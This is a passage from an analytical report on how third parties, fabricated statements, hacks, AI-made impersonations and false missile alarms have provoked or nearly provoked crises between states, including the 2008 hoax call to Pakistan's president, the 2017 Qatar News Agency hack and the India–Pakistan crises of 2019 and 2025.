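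Pakistan kept trying to involve outsiders in later crises. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* describes Pakistan's signals as partly meant to get third parties to calm things down on terms that suited Pakistan. The same study, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also published, found no public evidence that Pakistan took even the first steps towards using nuclear weapons in any of these crises. Much of the signalling was what the study calls noise, meant to warn India and outside powers.

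### Third parties who wanted others to fight

All these governments wanted help for themselves. A catalyst in the strict sense wants two others to fight each other. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, calls this strategy "bait and bleed" in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). The baiter provokes its rivals into a long war and stays out, keeping its own strength.

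Mearsheimer's example is Catherine the Great of Russia, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs to keep them out of her way. War broke out in April 1792, and her army invaded Poland the next month. But France declared the war, and the courts in Vienna and Berlin had their own reasons to fight the revolutionaries. Mearsheimer doubts that Catherine's efforts made much difference, and he found few other cases. Rivals can usually see why a bystander would like them to fight. Prolonging a war that has already begun is easier. In 1941 Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested doing this by helping whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing.

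Israeli military intelligence had a more modest aim in the Lavon affair of 1954. It wanted British troops to stay in the Suez Canal zone, which Britain was preparing to leave. It used a ring of Egyptian Jews to plant small bombs at Egyptian, American and British sites, including libraries and cinemas. It hoped the West would blame local extremists and lose confidence in the Egyptian government. One device caught fire in the pocket of a young man on his way to a cinema in Alexandria, and the police soon arrested the ring.

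An Israeli sabotage ring set off bombs in Egypt in 1954, but the plot failed because police caught the bombers before London or Washington had blamed the wrong culprit. Britain signed the agreement to withdraw from the Suez Canal zone that October. Egypt executed two members of the ring, and Pinhas Lavon, the Israeli defence minister, resigned the following year.

If a false flag was never exposed, historians still blame the wrong party for it, so failures are overrepresented among the known cases. Some small successes have probably gone undetected. A false flag that started a major war is less likely to have been missed, since historians have spent decades in the archives studying how major wars began.

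### Armed groups

An armed group may have more to gain from a war between states than another government does. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and within weeks the two countries had massed hundreds of thousands of soldiers along their border. Pakistan had to move troops away from its Afghan frontier while al-Qaeda members were fleeing across it. In January 2010 Gates, by then defence secretary, said in New Delhi that al-Qaeda and its allies were trying to provoke a conflict between India and Pakistan.

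Gates was inferring a motive, and al-Qaeda could have benefited from the mobilisation without planning it. The groups that India blamed for the worst attacks had an older aim, to end Indian rule in Kashmir, and Pakistan's security services had long supported them. These groups are doubtful examples of a third party, because a hidden catalyst relies on the victim blaming the wrong state, and India isn't making that kind of mistake when it holds Pakistan responsible for groups that Pakistan has helped.

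Such groups also have something to lose from a full-scale war. The Belfer Center's *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* describes them as sheltering behind Pakistan's nuclear threats, which let them attack Indian cities with virtual impunity. India has since struck Pakistani territory, so the claim of impunity is out of date. But a group that depends on a state's protection has reason to prefer lasting tension to a war that might destroy its protector.

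In *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack* (2010), Robert Ayson, a strategist in New Zealand, called it "just possible" that a terrorist group's nuclear attack could lead to a massive nuclear exchange between states. He conceded that it takes some imagination to see how an attack on the United States would draw in Russia or China.

Investigators might trace the bomb's material to Russian stocks while Russia denied having lost any. American officials might refuse to believe that terrorists had acted alone, and in a period of bad relations they might be slow to rule out Russian or Chinese involvement. The United States might also put its forces on alert, which could start the exchange Kahn had described, in which each side misreads the other's precautions.

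Hayes, who takes up Ayson's argument, gives several reasons to doubt that a terrorist nuclear attack would lead to nuclear war between states. A terrorist bomb would not destroy a nuclear-armed state, so a non-nuclear war is the likelier result, especially if the group turned out to have a state sponsor. Further coincidences would be needed before states used nuclear weapons. He also thinks the group would almost certainly be found and destroyed, either during the attack or in the hunt afterward. That should deter a government, but it may not deter people who expect to die. How quickly investigators could trace the bomb would matter more, because a wrongly suspected state is in the most danger before they identify the source.

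A group would also have to get a bomb. Hayes cites a survey of 80 actual or planned attacks on nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2016. Of these, 32 posed a substantial, verified threat, and insiders took part in 44 per cent of those. None led to a nuclear explosion. Martha Crenshaw, a terrorism scholar commenting on a draft of his paper, wrote that nobody knows why terrorists have not turned to nuclear and similar weapons, but that conventional attacks seem to serve them well enough.

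Kahn was right to take the desperate state more seriously than the ambitious one, although desperate states have mostly looked for a rescuer. The governments that got larger powers to act did so openly and appealed to interests those powers already had, so they didn't need to deceive anyone. They obtained arms and diplomatic help, though some lost many lives or much later aid as a result. Attacks by armed groups have led two nuclear-armed states to mobilise and, in later crises, to exchange strikes, but mostly when the state attacked already held its rival responsible for the groups. No outsider is known to have provoked a war between nuclear powers by hiding its own role and shifting the blame.

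## Have fabricated statements or hacked news outlets caused real crises?

False statements have contributed to at least two crises between states this century, though neither ended in fighting. One false statement alarmed a nuclear-armed government for about a day. Another did far more lasting damage, but the governments that acted on it may have known it was false.

### A minister believes a fake story

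On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Readers had good reasons to doubt the story. Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* pointed out that it quoted Moshe Ya'alon, who had already left the post. Millennium Post's *Fake news report leads Pakistan minister to issue nuke threat against Israel* (2016) relayed a New York Times account that the same site had carried a headline about Hillary Clinton staging a military coup against Donald Trump.

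Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, believed the AWD News story and wrote on Twitter on 23 December that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The next day the Israeli defence ministry replied on Twitter that Ya'alon had never said that. Asif then deleted his tweet, according to NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences*. The story went undenied for four days, but for only about a day after Asif responded to it. Reuters reported in 2018 that AWD News belonged to a network of sites spreading Iranian propaganda. That would make the story's author an outsider, but it doesn't show that anyone in Tehran wanted Israel and Pakistan to fight.

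No military action followed. Pakistan doesn't recognise Israel, but the two countries share no border and were not in a crisis. The invented threat applied only if Pakistan sent troops to Syria, so nobody in Islamabad had to make a quick decision. NTI raises the possibility of a similar mistake during a diplomatic crisis, and something like that had already happened to Pakistan eight years earlier.

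### The hoax call of November 2008

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed more than 170 people. Late on 28 November, a man called the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those behind the attack.

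The president's staff were supposed to write down the number and the message, and consult the foreign ministry and Pakistan's mission in Delhi before calling back. Dawn's sources said they did none of this. Many in the presidency concluded that India was preparing for war. The prime minister's advisers told him to hurry back from Lahore. The government sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to collect Pakistan's foreign minister, who already had a seat on a flight that evening. Fighter jets flew patrols with live ammunition. Security officials told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

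For *The Unfinished Crisis*, Nayak and Krepon (2012) interviewed American officials who dealt with the call and had worried that Pakistan, now expecting an Indian attack, might attack first. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, couldn't reach Mukherjee by phone and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was about to go to war. He was campaigning in his constituency. When he called back, he asked whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were about to start a war, according to her memoir, as quoted by Rediff (2011).

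Mukherjee's denial didn't settle the matter even within the Indian government. On 1 December a senior official in his ministry told the Americans that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari, but she withdrew the statement two days later. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reports this from leaked American cables. The US ambassador suspected an innocent mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared notes in case Zardari rang, and the official had probably assumed that the conversation took place.

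The alarm lasted about 24 hours, but on 6 December Pakistan's information minister still insisted that staff had verified the hoax call and that it came from an official number at the Indian foreign ministry, Dawn reported. Mukherjee issued a public denial the next day. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), he said it was worrying that a neighbour might even consider acting on such a call.

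A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Pakistani prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Unnamed investigators told the paper that Sheikh had used a hidden mobile phone with a British SIM card and wanted to raise tension between the two countries. He first rang Mukherjee's office, claiming to be the president of Pakistan. Indian officials began checking the call, and an operator told him the minister would get back to him. He then rang Zardari, claiming to be Mukherjee.

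The investigators also believed that the Indian number came from a call the Indian foreign ministry had made to the presidency to check on the first one. If so, Delhi's precaution gave Islamabad its best evidence that the hoax call was genuine. But the whole account depends on unnamed sources, and the army's spokesman did not believe its claim that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief.

In his Modern War Institute article, Johnson calls an attempt to make two states blame each other a "double-sided catalytic attack." If the investigators were right, Sheikh tried something very similar from a prison cell. It would be the clearest known attempt by an outsider to provoke two nuclear-armed states by deception, and it led one of them to prepare for war.

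How close it came to causing one is less clear. A former White House official told Nayak and Krepon that the call "changed everything", but most of the American officials they interviewed considered the crisis after Mumbai less dangerous than the ones in 1999 and 2001–02. Even without a hoax, Pakistan's leaders had reasons to fear an Indian attack, since the gunmen had come from Pakistan. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, summarising Rice's memoir, attributes the Pakistani alarm to tough talk by the real Mukherjee. He had spoken to Pakistan's foreign minister that evening, though both men later said he had made no threats.

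Pakistan took precautions but did not attack anyone, so the chain stopped before the fourth link. India did not take precautions in response. If it had, that could have started the spiral Kahn described. India's foreign secretary told the American ambassador on 29 November that nobody was mobilising.

### Did the hack cause the break with Qatar?

On 24 May 2017, hackers posted false quotations from Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency. The quotations, in a report about a military ceremony, had him calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas, according to The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a republished Washington Post story. *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency* (2017), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the hacking file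 was installed in April and the false report was posted at 12:13 am.

Qatar sent out alerts within 45 minutes saying the quotations were false, but Saudi state media kept broadcasting them. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media. On 5 June they cut ties with Qatar, and the Saudi-led countries closed their borders to it and ordered its citizens to leave. The blockade lasted more than three and a half years, until January 2021.

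In July 2017 unnamed American intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the planned hack on 23 May. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried it out itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE's ambassador in Washington called the story false, and DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017) reports that Anwar Gargash, a UAE minister, also denied it. The New Arab's *Qatar has evidence 'blockading country' was behind government hack* (2017) reports that Qatar's investigators said they had traced the hack to internet addresses in one of the four blockading countries. The American account is more credible than the Qatari one because Washington had military ties with both sides, but it still came from anonymous officials describing intelligence that outsiders could not examine.

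The four governments seem to have had reasons beyond the fabricated quotations for breaking off relations with Qatar. After Qatar disowned the quotations, they had twelve days to drop the matter or ask for proof, but they cut ties anyway. They then presented thirteen demands, which included closing the Al Jazeera television network and expelling people they considered terrorists. These went far beyond anything the emir had supposedly said that night. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had made similar complaints in 2013, when they accused Qatar of sheltering their dissidents, supporting the Muslim Brotherhood and using its media to destabilise its neighbours. The US State Department suggested that the charge of financing terrorism was a cover for old grievances.

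*Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the quotations a pretext. Qatar has an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence mostly supports it. The hack may have affected the timing of the boycott, but another plausible explanation is that the four governments expected American support. Trump had just visited Riyadh and praised the Saudi king, and he later claimed some credit for the boycott.

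The American officials did not know whether the other three governments had taken part in the plan. If Saudi leaders didn't know about it, the UAE may have deceived an ally into acting on an existing quarrel, which is close to what a catalyst does. If all four governments knew, the false quotations were aimed at the public and served the same purpose as the Soviet shelling of Mainila.

### The Ems telegram

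Someone can also provoke a crisis by cutting a few words from a genuine document. In July 1870 France wanted King Wilhelm I of Prussia to promise that he would never again support a relative's candidacy for the Spanish throne. The French ambassador asked him for this promise at the spa town of Ems on 13 July, and the king politely refused. One of the king's officials telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, with permission to publish it. Bismarck shortened it so that the king appeared to have snubbed the ambassador, and gave it to the press that evening. France declared war six days later.

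Checking whether the telegram was authentic would not have exposed the editing, because the original message and the meeting it described were both real. French ministers had a better source in their own ambassador, whose reports described no insult, but they had already staked their prestige on the demand, and crowds in Paris were calling for war. Bismarck wasn't a third party, since his own country fought in the war. But an outsider who obtained a genuine message could edit it in the same way, and the government that sent it could not simply deny that it existed.

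### Two imitations made with AI

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted a deepfake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. The video used AI to imitate him telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted the body badly and the voice sounded wrong, and there is no sign that any unit obeyed. Zelensky responded with his own video the same day. His government had warned about two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, so many Ukrainians were expecting it. Ukrainians suspected Russia, but nobody has publicly identified the makers.

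Later software can produce more convincing fakes than that crude video. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable on 3 July. American officials said the attempts had failed, and no government is known to have changed its policy because of them. The department had not identified the impostor but thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts.

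Neither imitation is a direct test of catalytic war, because the first was meant to make an army stop fighting and the second seems to have been an attempt to steal something. But the Rubio case shows that an impostor could contact foreign ministers without breaking into a government network. A private message may also take longer to expose than a public video, because fewer people see it and the person impersonated may not hear about it for days.

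### What made a fabrication effective?

An existing quarrel seems to matter a great deal. Pakistan and the Gulf states took serious measures against countries they already distrusted, whereas the AWD News story led only to a tweet. But a quarrel isn't enough, since the Zelensky deepfake failed even though Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

A trusted channel seems to matter less. Asif believed an obscure website, while the fake Zelensky convinced few people even though it appeared on a real television station's website. The speed of the reply may have counted for more. Ukrainians could easily find Zelensky and see his face. Mukherjee was hard to reach when American and Pakistani officials most wanted to hear from him, and his silence made the threat seem more credible.

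The best evidence on whether checking helps comes from the 2008 calls, because the same man apparently tried to reach several governments on the same night. Officials in Delhi stopped to verify his identity, and the State Department's operations centre refused to put him through to Rice, but Zardari's staff skipped the usual procedure and connected him. This suggests an ordinary call-back would have prevented most of the alarm, and Dawn reported that Pakistan tightened its procedures afterwards. Checking does much less good when leaders already want a confrontation, as when the four governments broke with Qatar even though they had heard its denial almost at once.

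The hoax caller's lie also held for only about a day, which was long enough to get armed jets into the air but too short to move an army from one border to another. Because he had threatened a future attack, Pakistan's leaders could wait and watch for signs of it.

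## How have harmless events been mistaken for an attack?

Officers whose screens show missiles in flight have only minutes to work out what is happening, unlike the Pakistani leaders who received the hoax call. In some cases, the cause has been a falling piece of space junk, a research rocket or reflected sunlight.

In April 1958 Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, warned the Security Council that American bombers might fly towards the Soviet Union because of geese or a meteor on a radar screen. If Soviet bombers took off for the same reason, he added, the two fleets would see each other over the Arctic and each would conclude that a real attack had begun. Kahn quoted this speech in his Daedalus essay, but thought geese or a meteorite were very unlikely to set off a retaliatory strike unless one side carelessly built a force that reacted quickly and couldn't be recalled.

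### How officers assess a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators after two false alarms in June 1980, describes how the American system worked. After infrared satellites detected a possible launch, ground radars looked for the missile itself. They were expected to find one fired from a submarine within minutes and one fired from the Soviet Union several minutes later. Sunlight or a fire could look like a missile's heat to the satellites, but was unlikely to show up on radar as a solid object following a missile's path.

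Duty officers at four command posts then confer. If they can't rule out a threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference adds the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, about one every four days, on detections that might have threatened North America. They called only four Threat Assessment Conferences and no Missile Attack Conference. President Jimmy Carter had joined a Missile Attack Conference as a drill in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

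An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Detection takes roughly a minute, radar confirmation another ten and the conferences about five. That would leave the president less than a quarter of an hour to decide and send an order. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave much less. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that officers dismissed a false alarm in November 1979 after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles.

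William Odom's memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) describes a false alarm on 3 October that year. Odom, an aide to Carter's national security adviser, answered the phone at four in the morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer decided not to raise the alarm further because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line at once, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

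Precautions can begin before officers have finished checking a warning. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD, the command that assesses warnings for North America, randomly replaced zeros with 2s in messages. A display at the bomber command showed 2 incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed what happened next from declassified papers. Within about two minutes the bomber command had ordered its crews to start their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing, and the numbers differed between command posts, so officers soon concluded that the data were false. They held a Threat Assessment Conference anyway, a command aircraft took off in the Pacific, and the alert lasted 33 minutes. When the fault recurred three days later, the crews started their engines again.

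Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machine's mistake and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, was less reassured, because officers had kept following their procedures after they had good reason to stop. Nobody took an irreversible step, which supports the senators' conclusion. But a Soviet observer would have seen American bombers preparing to take off, and Kahn had warned that a rival might misread such a precaution.

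### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large four-stage rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Operators at a Russian radar station in the Arctic thought it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile was alarming because the Russian military had considered that one might explode at high altitude and blind its radars before a larger attack.

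On 21 December, Norway's foreign ministry had warned embassies in Oslo that three rockets would be launched between 15 January and 10 February, on days that would depend on scientific conditions. The warning does not seem to have reached the radar crews, and nobody has established why. The letter may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or someone may have filed it without noticing that one of the rockets was much bigger than usual. Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, so another notice would hardly have stood out. A 1988 agreement required Washington and Moscow to tell each other about ballistic missile launches, but Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that it did not cover a scientific rocket.

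The next day Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents accounts like his alongside Russian ones, many of them much calmer. An officer at the warning station told the newspaper Izvestia that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reached Yeltsin's briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews.

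Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day, and he rated the incident's danger at 3 out of 10.

Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence because he had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's reputation as a military power, and within two days the newspaper Kommersant suggested that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's strength. The services that ran the warning system also wanted to look useful, since the missile forces were trying to take control of parts of it.

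Podvig's best argument does not depend on whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase. He said that standard Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and that the system was not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum. The danger was therefore probably small. But relations were also unusually good, and Russia and the United States had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming their missiles at each other, so the incident is weak evidence of how Russian officers would have reacted to the same rocket during a crisis.

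### The meteoroid of 2002

In June 2002 India and Pakistan still had their armies massed along the border after the attack on the Indian parliament. On 6 June American satellites detected an explosion over the Mediterranean with about the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It came from a small asteroid, perhaps 5 to 10 metres across, breaking up in the atmosphere.

Brigadier General Simon Worden of US Strategic Command told Congress that the satellites saw about 30 such asteroid bursts a year, but that this was one of the largest ever (Worden, 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). If it had come a few hours earlier at the same latitude, he said, it might have exploded over India or Pakistan. As far as he knew, neither country had sensors that could tell an asteroid from a nuclear bomb, and he thought the panic could have started a nuclear war.

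The geography is about right. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, and Islamabad is roughly 50 degrees east of the central Mediterranean, so the difference is a little over three hours. It is much less certain that the flash would have led to war. Worden expected only minor damage to a ship directly underneath. A city below the burst would still have been standing, with no radioactive fallout, and its government could have confirmed this by telephone. In February 2013 a far more powerful meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people without causing a crisis, though Russia was not on the brink of war at the time.

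American officials quickly identified the 2002 burst as a meteor and could have told both governments, SpaceNews reported. But such data normally took several weeks to release, so a prompt warning would have required an exception. Worden proposed adding fewer than ten people to the existing warning centres to provide this information quickly. He was campaigning for more attention to asteroids, which may have influenced how he described the danger, but the proposal was cheap and made sense even if a war was very unlikely. David Morrison, a scientist who commented on Worden's earlier speech, *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* (2002), also supported releasing the data faster.

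### The missile in Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the report. President Zelensky blamed Russia. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and said the missile was Russian-made. That did not show who had fired it, because Ukraine's air defences also used missiles of Soviet design.

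Within hours President Joe Biden said the missile's path made it unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Zelensky disputed this at first.

Unlike the Russian radar operators in 1995, Polish officials were dealing with a real explosion and real deaths, and had to work out who had fired the missile. Blame fell on Russia for a few hours, but the governments that would have had to retaliate did not act on it. They had tracking data, and waiting overnight did not put their forces at risk. Like Kahn's desperate nation, Ukraine would have gained a great deal from NATO's entry into the war, but there is no evidence that it meant to hit Poland.

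### How a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

Bayes' rule, introduced earlier, shows how much an alarm's effect can depend on when it comes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alarm is 1,000 times more likely to sound during an attack than at other times. On a calm day, officers might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 before the alarm sounds. The alarm multiplies those odds of 1 to 99,999 by 1,000, giving about 1 to 100, so the chance of a real attack is still only about 1 per cent.

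Now suppose a crisis has already raised the chance to 1 in 50. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 49, and the same alarm raises them to about 20 to 1, a 95 per cent chance. That is above both thresholds for striking first in the earlier example. The table also includes a weaker alarm and a stronger one.

| How much likelier the alarm is during an attack | Chance of attack after the alarm, calm day | Chance of attack after the alarm, crisis |
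|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.1 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 1 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10,000 times | 9 per cent | 99.5 per cent |

A weak alarm during the crisis is much more worrying than a strong one on the calm day. On these figures, a false signal on a calm day would have to be about 2,000 times more convincing to have the same effect as one during the crisis. Timing may therefore matter more to a catalyst than the quality of the deception.

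The result depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 50, which is high for the chance that missiles are on their way at a particular moment. If the crisis had raised the chance only to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would bring it to about 50 per cent.

A second sensor can make a false alarm much less convincing. Suppose a radar would miss a real attack only 1 time in 100. If it shows nothing, the estimated probability of an attack in the crisis example falls from 95 per cent to about 17 per cent. This check is most useful in a crisis, but that is also when leaders are most tempted to skip it. It works only if the two sensors don't share a fault and officers wait for the second reading.

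On 26 September 1983, at a very tense time, reflected sunlight caused a Soviet satellite system to report one American missile and then four more. Other satellites appeared to confirm the launches, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability grade. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a false alarm because radar had not confirmed the launches and he thought the Americans would not start a war with five missiles from a single base.

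According to Chatham House, Petrov was standing in for a sick colleague and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Another officer might have reported the warning as real, but that would not necessarily have led to a launch. Experts believe the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only once it was under attack, and some think the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Officers still rejected a seemingly reliable alarm in one of the worst months of the Cold War, which is evidence that a catalyst would need more than good timing.

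### Every known alarm ended safely

No government is known to have fired a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured Carter in a June 1980 memo that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data, Time reported when the memo became public. The false alarms also ended safely for different reasons, including a missing radar track in 1979, nonsensical numbers in 1980 and Petrov's doubts in 1983. Having several ways to catch a mistake is safer than relying on a single check.

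But this record is biased, because a false alarm that led to a nuclear war between the superpowers would have left few people to study it. The record also contains few serious alarms. If each of the four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about two times in three. The real risk was surely much lower, but four cases are too few to prove that.

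Secrecy and missing records make the risk harder to judge. The public first heard of Petrov's alarm in the 1990s, and the US government declassified Odom's memo in 2013. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, though officials guessed that there were two or three a year. Other countries may have had alarms they never disclosed.

Soviet officers made a similar, fatal mistake less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. On 1 September 1983 a South Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, near where an American spy plane had been flying, and ground controllers confused the two. A fighter pilot reported that the plane had flashing lights, but he was ordered to fire and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers acted on a mistaken identification when the decision was whether to shoot down one aircraft, so part of the restraint in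 the nuclear cases may have come from fear of the consequences rather than skill at recognising harmless events.

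## What did false information do in the India–Pakistan crises of 2019 and 2025?

On 27 February 2019, during an air battle with Pakistan, an Indian missile crew near Srinagar mistook an Indian air force helicopter for an intruder and shot it down, killing six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. The air force did not admit the mistake until October. Soviet officers had made much the same mistake in 1983, when they shot down the Korean airliner.

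The crew had very little time to decide, but the two governments had days, long enough for false reports to reach ministers, their advisers and the voters they answered to. The crises of 2019 and 2025 are the best recent evidence of how large amounts of false information affect a confrontation between nuclear powers.

### Pulwama and Balakot, February 2019

The first crisis began on 14 February 2019, when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India said was one of the group's training camps, near the Pakistani town of Balakot. The next day Pakistan sent its own aircraft, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot. It released him on 1 March, and the crisis subsided.

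Both governments made claims that proved false or doubtful. India announced that the bombs had killed a very large number of militants, but commercial satellite images showed the buildings still standing. Pakistan's military spokesman said his side had captured two pilots and corrected himself later that day. India also said the MiG-21's pilot had shot down a Pakistani F-16 before he was hit. In April, *Foreign Policy* reported that American officials had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing, but India has stood by its claim.

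Social media users passed off a video-game clip as footage of the Balakot raid, photos of victims of a 2005 earthquake as photos of dead militants, and images of old Indian jet crashes as new losses. *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (2020) examined how Twitter users in both countries turned to polarising language as tension rose, but it did not claim that anyone had organised this shift.

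On 1 April 2019 Facebook removed 103 pages, groups and accounts that it traced to employees of the Pakistani military's media wing, and 687 pages and accounts linked to people in the IT cell of Congress, India's main opposition party. Facebook acted because the operators had hidden who they were, not because their posts were false. The removals therefore show that organised, covert networks existed, but not that they affected the February crisis. India was also about to hold a general election, which gave the Congress network an obvious domestic purpose.

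The disputed claims may even have helped end the fighting. India could tell its public that it had killed many militants, and Pakistan could say that the bombs had hit an empty hillside and that it had won the air battle, so neither government needed to strike again to satisfy its own people.

### Pahalgam and the fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement and called the attack an Indian false flag, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study based on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from the two countries. No public evidence supports the false-flag claim.

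A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack, then withdrew the claim a few days later and said hackers had posted it. In July the United States put the group on its terrorist list and treated the original claim as genuine. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) notes that India released little evidence tying Pakistan to the group. Most other governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because Pakistan had long supported militants, so no one needed to fabricate evidence to direct the blame.

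On 23 April India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Within hours Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed six, and the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. The two sides attacked each other with drones, missiles and shellfire until 10 May. After American diplomacy, their heads of military operations agreed to a ceasefire over a hotline that day. Probably fewer than 200 people died.

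### Cities that did not fall

On the night of 8 May 2025, Indian television falsely reported that India's navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, that Indian forces had taken Islamabad, and that General Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, was under arrest. Pakistan promoted Munir to field marshal later that month. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) also describes a false report that separatists had seized the city of Quetta.

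ISD, a London research group that studies extremism and disinformation, traced the story about Karachi almost to its start in *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). A Hindu nationalist account posted that the whole port was in ashes. Other users added supposed evidence, including footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia and a stock photograph of an Indian aircraft carrier. At least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack based on such posts. On 9 May the port's own account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port said the account had been hacked, but nobody has publicly identified the hacker.

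Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan* summarises an investigation by the Post, which interviewed more than two dozen journalists. One of them received a private message that a coup was under way and immediately posted it on X. Others copied the post, and major networks broadcast the false story. The Post reported that the message came from Prasar Bharati, India's state-owned broadcaster, but that doesn't establish whether an official invented the story or an employee believed a rumour.

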